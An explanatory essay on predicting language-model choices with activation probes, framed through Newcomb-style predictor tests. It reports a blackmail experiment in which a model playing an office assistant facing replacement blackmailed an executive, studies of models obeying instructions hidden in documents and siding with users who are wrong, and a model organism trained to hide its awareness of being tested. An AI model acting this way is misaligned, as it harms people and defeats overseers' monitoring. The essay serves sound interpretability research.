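Programs make it easier to say what "reasoning differently" means. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) treats Newcomb's problem as a program that takes the agent's policy as its input. One line runs the policy to get the prediction and fills the box accordingly. A later line runs the same policy again to get the actual choice. Replacing the policy changes both results because both lines run it. If the predictor went by nationality instead, the first line would look up a passport, and replacing the policy would not change the prediction.

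The post describes CDT as adding a line, after the prediction, that overrides the policy's choice. It compares this to a cosmic ray that strikes the agent's hardware at the last moment, making her take both boxes after the predictor has correctly identified her as a one-boxer. If the agent could override her policy in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, two-boxing would be right.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses the same contrast in causal diagrams. It gives each variable a second variable that represents the mechanism behind it. The mechanism behind the agent's decision is her decision rule, and in Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on that rule. CDT still applies the "do" operator to the decision, but FDT now applies it to the rule instead of the output of a function. This avoids supposing an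 impossible output in Newcomb's problem, because the agent could have had a different rule when the predictor examined her.

This suggests a two-part test that an outside experimenter could run on a predictor. First, the experimenter changes the agent's decision procedure so that it produces a different choice, keeping her input and everything else the predictor might use as a correlate fixed. The experimenter makes this change before the predictor makes its prediction, then checks whether the prediction changes to match. Second, the experimenter changes features of the agent's input or background that have no bearing on the choice, confirms that the agent still chooses as before, and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

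In the toy model, the first half of the test measures d exactly. The chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing is d + (1 − d)c when the experimenter installs a one-boxing procedure and (1 − d)c when she installs a two-boxing one. The difference is d, whatever the value of c. Of the three predictors that are right 90% of the time, the one with d = 0 would not respond to the change in procedure, while the other two would follow it 40% and 80% of the time.

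Real predictors needn't be simple mixtures of the two extremes. One might forecast one-boxing only for Scots whose decision procedure outputs one-boxing. If an experimenter tests it on a Scot and varies only her procedure, the forecast follows every change, and the predictor looks like a perfect model of her. The experimenter can detect its reliance on nationality by keeping her one-boxing procedure fixed and changing only the nationality on her file, which changes the forecast.

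A test of whether a prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure must change the procedure without introducing a new correlate. The precommitment test was weak because signing a contract gave the predictor something else to read. The experimenter must also assign decision rules at random before the prediction is made. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could in principle estimate the quantities CDT needs by assigning *acts* to agents at random, provided a predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. But that experiment would break the link between choice and prediction however good the predictor was, so it couldn't measure dependence on the procedure.

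The test doesn't work for a twin that wasn't made by examining the agent. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, two agents are compiled from the same source code, and changing one compiled program doesn't change the other. Both change only if we suppose that the code compiles differently everywhere, which is the "logical" kind of dependence that critics find obscure.

As with the precommitment test, a causal decision theorist can accept the result and still take both boxes. Neal criticises philosophers who treat the choice as made before the prediction, because people can reconsider and reach a new conclusion.

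With people, the test is mostly hypothetical. An experimenter could hardly teach randomly chosen participants an argument for two-boxing without also changing their mood, their vocabulary and how confident they look. With a program, she can replace the part that makes the choice and keep the input exactly the same.

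## What a probe on a language model's activations reads

Anyone who has a language model's weights can inspect every number it computes on the way to a choice. A predictor with that access can stop the computation partway and apply a simple formula, called a probe, to the numbers computed so far. During 2026 several research groups used probes to forecast whether a model would call a software tool, refuse a request or answer yes to a question. Some of these forecasts were very accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a probe is more like the predictor that checks nationality or the one that models how the agent reasons.

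### From prompt to choice

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", as Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with information from other tokens. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

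The model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. In the models discussed here, the activations at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the last prompt token is the first place where they can reflect the whole prompt. The model also computes its first output token from the activations there. Researchers who want to detect a choice early usually look at this point.

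Reasoning models write a stretch of intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Randomness comes from how the software picks tokens. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same text every time. At a temperature of 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a chance difference in wording early in the reasoning can affect what the model finally does.

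### How researchers train a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, lets each run finish and records the choice as y, which is 1 if the model called a tool, say, and 0 if it didn't. She then goes back to one layer and one position in the text, and saves the activation vector x from that place for every run. A linear probe turns x into a probability:

ŷ = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

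The expression w · x means that the probe multiplies each activation by its own coefficient and adds up the results. The function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the w and b that make this sum over all the runs as small as possible:

−Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

This penalizes confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong. The model's own weights don't change.

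A simpler method skips most of the fitting. The researcher averages the activations over the runs that ended in "yes", does the same for the runs that ended in "no", and subtracts:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

She then scores a new run by how closely its activations point in the direction of w.

A single vector can hold thousands of activations, so a probe can easily memorize its training runs and must be tested on new ones. Researchers usually report its performance on these as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" run above a random "no" run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The accuracy of yes-or-no forecasts can be lower than the AUROC, because it also depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. Picking the best layer after seeing the test scores also inflates the result. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing layers using only the training data.

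Researchers have reason to keep probes simple, because a large neural network trained on the same activations might compute the choice from the information they contain about the prompt. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so if it predicts the choice accurately, the language model has already put the relevant information into a usable form.

### Before the first sampled token

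Nothing random happens before the software picks the first output token. Until then, the activations are a function f(p, θ) of the prompt p and the model's weights θ, and the probe's forecast is σ(w · f(p, θ) + b). Since θ is fixed throughout an experiment, the forecast varies only with the prompt.

Even though the probe's output is a function of the prompt, it may be more than a correlate of the choice. At a temperature of 0, the final choice is also a function of the prompt and the weights, and it is still the output of the model's decision procedure. Whether the probe has found a mere correlate depends on which function of the prompt it has learned. It may have learned a property that goes with the choice but plays no part in producing it, or it may be detecting an intermediate result that the model goes on to use.

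Suppose a user asks a model to play the song "Baby Shark", the only available tool sets the volume, and a probe correctly predicts that the model won't call it. The probe might be responding to the shortness of the request, if short requests in the training data seldom led to tool calls. It would then work like the predictor that goes by nationality. Or it might be responding to a state that will lead the model to write an apology, which would be a step in making the choice. A third possibility, which is harder to classify, is that the probe registers that no available tool fits the request. This is a fact about the prompt, but the model had to compare the request with the tool to represent it. If the model then uses the result of that comparison, the probe has read a step in its decision procedure. Otherwise, the probe has found a correlate that happens to be inside the model.

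The prompt and the weights determine the activations, so someone who had both, and unlimited computing power, would learn nothing more about the choice from the probe's reading. Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt's text is still useful, because the classifier lacks the weights. In *Why2Speak*, probes beat such a classifier only modestly before the reasoning began.

Randomness in sampling also limits how accurate any early probe can be. If a model at a temperature of 1 calls a tool on 70% of its runs with a certain prompt, no early forecast can be right more than 70% of the time on that prompt, as with the program that one-boxes at random 70% of the time. An experiment that repeated only this prompt would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the activations before the first token would be the same in every run, and so would the probe's score. A high AUROC before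 the reasoning starts is therefore possible only if the model is very likely to call the tool on some prompts and very unlikely to on others.

### Choices readable before any reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of whether to call a tool, using two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each When2Call prompt combines a user's request with a list of tools, which may be empty. Calling a tool is the right response to about 57% of these prompts. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it can't help. The researchers saved activations just before the first reasoning token, at several points during the reasoning and at its end. They then trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position.

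Before the model began reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it was close to 1 again by the end. The forecasts made before the reasoning and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time, and the later forecast almost perfectly matched what the model did.

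Agreement of just over 80% leaves some room for the reasoning to change the outcome, since the two forecasts could differ in nearly one run in five. The dip is harder to interpret. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. But the activations just before the reasoning always come from the same position in the prompt format, whereas a point 5% of the way through the reasoning can fall on any word. This difference alone might make the choice harder for a linear probe to find.

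Some of the prompts also nearly determine the choice. For example, a model given an empty tool list can't call a tool. The BFCL prompts come from two collections, one in which no tool fits the request and one of straightforward tool calls, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the collection. The researchers do have evidence beyond prediction. They changed some of the model's choices by steering, which means adding a vector built from these early activations while the model runs.

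Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked a similar question about answers. They gave five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they took the activations at the final colon. For each model and kind of question, they built a difference-of-means probe from 500 examples and tested it on another 500. They shuffled which answer was labelled (A) and which (B), and trained the probe on the meaning of the answer, so it couldn't succeed by learning a preference for one letter.

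These are averages over the five models:

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Range across models | Change in accuracy from reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 |
| Social Chemistry (is an action acceptable?) | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports Understanding (is a sentence plausible?) | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 |
| Logical Deduction | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 |

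Cox and colleagues suggest that the results on Logical Deduction are weak because the models work out those answers during the reasoning. The averages across models fit this explanation, but the results for individual models don't. Gemma 2 9B gains 24 points from reasoning on this task, more than any other model, yet its answers are the easiest to predict beforehand. Gemma 2 2B gains nothing from reasoning on the task, and its answers are the hardest to predict. Perhaps the smaller model's answers depend on random sampling, which no early probe could predict.

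The accuracy figures largely rule out the possibility that the probe on these tasks detects only the correct answer, which is a fact about the question and not about the model. Gemma 2 2B gives the right answer to 77% of the anachronism questions after reasoning. If few of the other 23% were responses the researchers couldn't parse, a probe that detected only the correct answer could have an AUROC of at most (1 + 0.77)/2, or about 0.89, when predicting what the model says. The actual figure is 0.997, so the probe must be detecting something that also correlates with the model's errors. That could still be a surface feature of the question, if such features mislead the model.

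A probe can also read an answer that the model later changes. Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with a subtly altered version that implied the wrong answer. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were almost perfect, this changed between 52% and 78% of the answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 14%. The models apparently had an answer available before reasoning, but often changed it when the reasoning they were given implied a different one.

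The researchers doubt that their probes find anything as specific as "my answer is A". They think the probes find general concepts, such as plausibility or consistency in time, that are enough to determine the answer to a particular question. This is the third possibility in the "Baby Shark" example. A concept like "impossible" describes the sentence in the prompt, but the model has to use its knowledge of history before it can represent that concept.

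Refusals are also predictable early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open reasoning models thousands of harmful requests, along with harmless ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. A linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. They tested harmful and harmless requests separately as well as together, which matters because a probe can score well on a mixture just by recognizing which requests are harmful.

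Ri and colleagues then trained probes at 20 points along the user's request. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end. If the probes were responding to an alarming word or topic, the signal should appear wherever that word or topic did. The late rise suggests that the model brings information together just before it starts to write. However, a summary of the request would also be easiest to read at the end, so the probes may be detecting that rather than a decision about how to respond.

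Results for the same model can differ greatly between tasks. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, early probes did well on tool calls and refusals, but on the four question-answering tasks their AUROC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models settle most of their answers while reasoning, but given the results on refusals, that can't be true of every kind of choice.

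### When one prompt leads to several outcomes

The early results compare runs on different prompts. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single prompt leads to different choices. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models, on tests of six behaviours. Three were multiple-choice tests, including one about taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later. The other three tested refusal, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and siding with a user who was in the wrong. Between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and the behaviour.

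These figures are probably too low. If a model does the less common thing 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the prompt will seem to have only one outcome.

To find out when a response's outcome becomes settled, the researchers cut the response off after each sentence and had the model finish it at least ten times. They labelled each point with the fraction of endings that showed the behaviour. The model complied 70% of the time when continuing from "Okay, so I need to", the opening of one response to a harmful request, and 40% of the time from "Alright, so I need to", the opening of another response to the same request. This difference in wording hardly seems a reason for or against complying, yet it changed the odds considerably. In a case like this, the prompt and the weights fix only the odds, so a probe applied before the first token could at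 best read those odds.

Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to forecast these fractions from the activations at the end of each sentence. Across 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, and more than 70% of the time in 20 of them. Like the predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone, a probe can be accurate just because one outcome is common. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, obeyed the hidden instruction in about 85% of ordinary runs. A fairer measure is how far the forecast fractions were from the measured ones, and the probes' forecasts were closer than a constant forecast of the average in every setting.

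Neither measure rules out that the probe has only learned which prompts tend to produce the behaviour. In another experiment in the same paper, a model wrote several candidates for each next sentence, and a probe scored them. This probe was a small neural network instead of a linear one. On the test about immediate rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally chose the smaller, earlier reward 46% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring sentences raised this to 89%, and keeping the lowest-scoring ones reduced it to 5%. All the candidates followed the same prompt, so the probe must have been picking up something about the reasoning as well.

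An experiment on blackmail used only one prompt. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, played an office assistant that discovers it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. At a temperature of 1, it blackmailed the executive in about two thirds of the runs. The experimenter trained a probe for each of the model's 48 layers to distinguish 83 blackmail runs from a matched set of runs without blackmail.

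At the point where the model's written reasoning first mentioned the leverage, no probe did reliably better than chance once the experimenter corrected for testing so many layers. Just before the model acted, the AUROC was about 0.74. Because the experiment used a single prompt, a probe before the first token had to score 0.5, whatever the model was like. This result need not conflict with those on tool calls and refusals, where probes could read the choice before the reasoning began, because those early readings depended on differences between prompts.

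The more informative finding is that the probe still couldn't read the choice after the runs had begun to differ. This suggests that noticing the leverage didn't settle what the model would do. But the experiment used fewer than 200 runs from one model in one scenario, so it could have missed a weak signal at that point. Even the later reading puts about one in four pairs of runs in the wrong order.

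### Text already written and text about to come

A probe applied midway through the reasoning might succeed only because the model has already written down what it is going to do. Kortukov and colleagues separate features of the activations that *detect* a behaviour in existing text from features that *predict* it. To compare them, they trained a second set of probes only on activations from finished answers, where the behaviour had or hadn't already appeared. Researchers often use activations like these to build detectors and steering vectors. The second set was much worse than the first at forecasting behaviour from the early and middle parts of the reasoning, but it improved towards the end and did about as well on the final answers.

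A classifier that recognizes refusals after they occur is therefore poor at predicting them. The result also affects how to interpret the blackmail experiment, where the model may well have written by the end of its reasoning that it will send only honest emails. A probe that detected the meaning of that sentence would predict the act without finding any other sign of a decision.

The activations also contain information about upcoming words, so a reader of the probe can mistake the candidate a model is about to mention for the one it will choose. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at runs in which it eventually chose the right one. They took the activations one token before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. A probe trained on these activations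 to identify the candidate about to appear was correct 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to identify the final answer, was correct 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

The probe did read the final answer later. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, and 85.7% one token before. At that last position, the probe may simply have detected the next word, which someone who tested only there could mistake for the model's decision.

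The result reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, using a probe that could draw on the whole text so far. The final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate to be mentioned. The model, the task and the type of probe had all changed, so nobody can yet say which change caused the reversal.

The same caution applies to the nearly perfect forecasts of tool calls at the end of the reasoning, because the model is about to write the call. It applies less to forecasts made before the reasoning, since the model usually opens its reasoning with words that fit either choice. Ri and colleagues checked this for refusals. On the combined set of requests, a classifier given only the first reasoning token had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, while the probe on that token's activations reached at least 0.90.

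### Commitment before an answer is stated

Researchers can also ask when a model has settled on an answer without training a probe to find out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use the model's own probabilities. At any point in a response, they calculate how likely the model is to continue immediately with "yes" and how likely it is to continue with "no". For an answer that takes several tokens, they multiply the probabilities of the tokens, which is the same as adding their logarithms. They then take the difference:

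δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If "yes" has a probability of 8% and "no" has 1%, δ is log 8, or about 2.1. The remaining 91% belongs to other continuations, such as more reasoning, and doesn't affect δ. δ is positive when "yes" is more likely than "no", and negative when it is less likely.

They define three further quantities:

- The **answer onset** is the first token at which a simple text-matching program can tell what the answer is.
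- The **commitment time** is the earliest point before the onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the favoured answer never changes before the onset. A δ of 2 makes one answer about 7.4 times as likely as the other, which is a probability of 0.88 if those are the only two options.
- The **lead** is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the answer onset.

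In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line form with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally the verdict. The verdict appeared after about 43 tokens, and the average lead was 17 tokens. The lead was 17 and 20 tokens in two variants with different wording, and 31 tokens when the model had to say whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than the other.

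The form makes these leads less surprising. Once the model has written the total, a reader can tell whether it is even, and the next line states this, but only the verdict counts as the answer. The median lead for the original form was 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the total to the verdict, so in a typical run the model may have committed at about the time it finished the sum. The average is higher because the model committed much earlier in some runs.

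On the question comparing two sums, the verdict came after about 37 tokens and the model committed 31 tokens earlier, only five or six tokens into the response, when it had barely begun the arithmetic. The model was also wrong more often on this question, with an accuracy of 84%. In eight runs it committed to the wrong answer and then gave it, so δ follows the answer the model is going to give, whether or not it is correct.

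Commitment in this sense can be identified only once the answer appears, because until then the preference could change again. With the original form, the preference switched sides about four times per run on average. The measure also depends on which words count as "yes" and "no". It describes what the model would say if it had to answer immediately, which can differ from what it will say after more reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues finish the response many times from the same point, which measures what the model will say after more reasoning directly but takes far more computing time.

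Zhang and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0, so the prompt and the weights determined the answer before the first token. Restarting the model partway through would have reproduced the same text. A change in δ during such a run must therefore reflect how far the model has got in working out its answer, rather than chance.

They also trained linear probes to estimate δ from the activations. When the training and test examples had the same format, the estimates correlated with the true values at about 0.95. When they trained the probes on the other formats and tested them on a reworded version of the same sum, the correlation was only about 0.4. The model was answering the same question, and a probe trained on the new wording could still read its preference easily, so much of what the probes trained on other formats had learned was specific to the wording of their training prompts.

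## Ruling out features of the prompt

A probe can score well just by recognizing what kind of prompt the model has received. Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 questions about the weather and 100 arithmetic questions, and records whether it calls a tool:

| | Calls a tool | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 90 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 90 |

A probe that detects only the topic, and predicts a call for every weather question, is right in 180 of 200 runs, an accuracy of 0.90. Its AUROC is also 0.90. If the researcher picks one run with a call and one without at random, there is a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability that the run with the call is about weather and the other is about arithmetic. The probe ranks these pairs correctly. There is a 0.18 probability that the two runs share a topic, in which case the probe gives them the same score. A tie counts as half, so these pairs add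 0.09.

This probe works like the predictor that uses nationality. It predicts a call even for the ten weather questions that the model answers directly, and its AUROC on weather questions alone is 0.5. Researchers can therefore identify a probe that only detects the topic by scoring it separately on each kind of prompt, as long as they know what the kinds are.

A dataset can accidentally mix different kinds of prompt. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B reads a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak up, for example to correct a mistake, or to stay silent. The moments that called for speaking came from scenarios written for the purpose, while many of the others came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could do well by telling the two sources apart. When the researchers compared only cases from the same type of scenario, a probe applied before the reasoning began lost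 nearly all its advantage over a classifier given only the words of the prompt.

### Classifiers that see only the text

That word classifier is a text baseline. It counts the words in each prompt, gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset, and fits a linear formula much like a probe's. These are the results for comparisons within one type of scenario:

| What the classifier sees | AUROC |
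|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.631 |
| Activations before reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations after reasoning | 0.976 |

The difference of 0.033 before reasoning is no larger than the uncertainty reported for either figure. Probes applied a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning did about equally poorly, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, and the choice became readable only at the end.

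However, the comparison at the end is unfair to the baseline. The researchers warn that a late probe may be picking up what the model has already written, while the baseline sees only the prompt. A fair text baseline at that point would also have to read the reasoning.

In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, Sarfati compared a probe on the model's activations with predictors given its written reasoning. The model was working as a coding agent, and the probe forecast whether its next command would change a file that had existed before the model started work. The probe used activations at the token that opens a tool call, before the model had written any of the command. On 156 calls with written reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.994, while a word classifier and Claude Sonnet 5, both given the reasoning, each reached 0.893. On another 194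 calls without written reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.978.

The probe clearly did more than repeat the latest reasoning. But the methods it was compared with received only that reasoning, plus a short description of the setting in Claude's case. The activations could reflect the whole session so far, including earlier commands and their output. A classifier given the full transcript might have done much better.

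If a probe predicts the model's choice better than a word classifier does, that rules out only explanations based on which words appear in the prompt. "Don't search, just answer" and "Don't just answer, search" contain the same words, so a word classifier can't tell them apart. A probe that can may be detecting only what the user asked for, rather than the model's choice. A language model trained to predict the choice from the prompt would be a stronger baseline, but a capable model without that training may not be. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.480 for a language model judging without any training examples, compared with 0.651 for a simple word classifier.

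A tie with the baseline is also hard to interpret. If a model calls a weather tool whenever the prompt contains the word "forecast", a word classifier could predict its choices perfectly, and so could a probe that read the model's decision. Nobody could tell from the scores whether the probe was detecting the decision or the word.

A baseline that uses only the text of the prompt sometimes predicts a model's success better than a probe of its activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used activations from before the answer to predict whether a model would solve a problem. Their probes usually outperformed the text baselines, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, a classifier given only the length of the question reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on coding problems, a word classifier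 reached 0.83 and the probe 0.81.

*Before the Choice* (2026) reports a probe that did even worse against a baseline. The researchers tested whether activations before a choice between two actions reveal how the model would have continued after the action it rejects. The probe they had committed to in advance was right on 2.0% of 293 test pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given the text and the model's actual choice. The result covers one model, one family of symbolic tasks and one type of probe, so it doesn't show that models never represent the option they reject.

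As another control, researchers often retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels to measure how well the method can do by memorizing or by chance. Sarfati's probe fell to about 0.49 with shuffled labels. A probe that only detects the prompt's topic would easily pass this test, because shuffling also breaks the link between topic and choice. The control can rule out a probe that has found nothing, but it gives little evidence of what a successful probe has found.

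### Uncertainty as a rival explanation

A probe may beat every text baseline because it detects how unsure the model is. One common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's probabilities p for the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

This is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate it without a probe.

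Mishra and colleagues built 155 families of physics questions, each with four versions that differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer. In one family, the question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and also mentions that the laboratory floor has an area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answers 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigns to that answer is nearly two thirds lower for the largest floor than for the smallest. The researchers called a family "sensitive" if the log-probability of the right answer dropped by at least 0.5 from the first version to any other, and tried to predict which families were sensitive from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

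| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier fitted to output entropy | 0.727 |
| Probe trained on sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Probe trained on whether the model answers correctly | 0.766 |

To compare the sensitivity probe with entropy, the researchers resampled the families 10,000 times and scored both predictors on each sample. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so 135 families are too few to show which is better. The comparison also slightly favored the probe, because its score of 0.760 was the best from a search over 28 layers. If the researchers had compared the probe only with the word classifier, it would have seemed comfortably ahead, by 0.11.

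The last row concerns another rival explanation, that sensitive questions tend to be hard. After Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the probe's score that correctness could explain, its AUROC was still 0.738. Difficulty therefore explains some of what the probe detects, but probably not most of it.

Predicting choices raises the same problem as predicting sensitivity to an irrelevant detail, which isn't a choice. A model that is unsure of a fact may be more likely to look it up, so a probe could predict tool calls by detecting uncertainty. If the uncertainty leads the model to call the tool, the probe might still be detecting part of the decision procedure. An entropy baseline shows whether the probe adds anything to a signal that is easier to compute. If the two predict equally well, the comparison doesn't show whether uncertainty helps produce the choice or only accompanies it.

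For a choice, researchers can also use a more direct baseline by making the model answer without reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* by giving an empty block of reasoning to a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. A probe applied before the reasoning would have to predict the final answer more accurately than this to show that it detects anything about that answer beyond the model's first inclination.

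### What the task needs and what the model does

Some facts about a task are hard to extract from the prompt, so a probe that detects them can beat a word classifier by a wide margin but may still provide little information about the choice.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark in which some tasks need a tool and others don't. The tasks range from adding 20 and 20 to finding the determinant of a five-by-five matrix, and from naming the capital of France to looking up invented people. The researchers ran each model without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Across six models, a linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96.

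The models called tools far more often than they needed to. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 on the same tasks. A predictor that used the probe to forecast tool calls would therefore often be wrong, because it would forecast what a sensible model would do rather than what these models did.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need a tool but fail to act on that knowledge. "Know" may be too strong. The probe learned from 900 labelled examples which activations correlate with failure, but the result doesn't show that the model ever combines them that way. Large numbers and unfamiliar names in a prompt might be easy to detect in the activations even if the model draws no conclusion about its own abilities.

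The opposite mistake is possible with a model that uses tools sensibly. If it calls a tool on 90% of the tasks that need one and 10% of those that don't, the numbers are the same as in the weather example. A probe trained on the model's choices could then score 0.90 just by detecting whether a task needs a tool. To check for this, a researcher could test the probe only on tasks the model can solve without a tool, and see whether it distinguishes those where the model calls one anyway from the rest.

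Lugoloobi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between difficulty for people and difficulty for a model. They used problems from an American school mathematics competition, for which the results of many students give a difficulty score. The same activations, taken before the model answered, let them predict both this score and how often the model itself would succeed. They measured the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means that the probe puts the problems in exactly the right order:

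| Predictor | Difficulty for people | The model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Words of the problem | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |

The activations thus show how hard people find a problem much more clearly than whether this model will solve it. A probe trained on the model's success could get part of its score from human difficulty, which doesn't depend on the model. But human difficulty can't explain the whole score, because for GPT-OSS-20B the probe predicted which problems the model would fail better than the human difficulty scores did.

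With GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation for the model's own success fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest. One explanation is that success increasingly depends on what happens during the reasoning, which an early probe cannot detect. But the researchers estimated this model's success rates from only five attempts per problem. As the model solves more of the problems, its success rates also vary less between problems, so chance errors in the estimates matter more. The drop may therefore exaggerate the change in what the activations contain.

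### Trying the probe on new prompts

If a probe has learned to recognize a particular kind of prompt, it should fail when the prompts change. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognized that someone was testing it, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign using probes built on the original model, which had not been trained to produce it.

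The table gives AUROCs for two of these probes, read just before the reasoning starts. The researchers derived one from the difference between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. They built the other from cases where the original model's reasoning mentioned being tested and cases where it didn't.

| Benchmark | Probe from contrasting prompts | Probe from the model's reasoning |
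|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The first column's probe did very well on BBH, but it could have done so just by responding to some consequence of the prompt's opening word. Every BBH prompt in the experiment began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three benchmarks, where this shortcut wasn't available, the probe did no better than guessing.

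The failed transfer doesn't show that the model has no readable state, since the extra training may have changed the activations too much for the original model's probes to fit. The sign also seems to track only part of what the researchers wanted to measure. It appeared more often on prompts that the original model had called test questions, but slightly less often on prompts where that model had suspected the user of testing its behaviour. Some of the probes may have measured a different kind of recognition from the one that produces the sign.

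*Why2Speak* reports a clearer case of a probe failing even though the information was still there. A probe trained on three-line excerpts did little better than chance on full conversations because its weights were specific to the excerpt format. When the researchers trained new probes on the full conversations, the choice was again much easier to read after the reasoning than before it.

A probe that succeeds on new prompts may also be relying on features of the prompt. Mishra and colleagues fixed the weights of one probe and tested it on 15 families of physics questions that they wrote afterwards. Its AUROC was 0.820, higher than on the original families. But ten of the new families restated a quantity in different units, while five added a distracting number in the same units as the answer. The probe mostly gave high scores to the unit changes and low scores to the distractors. Within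 the two groups, its AUROC was only 0.69 and 0.67, so part of the pooled result came from recognizing the kind of question, as in the weather example.

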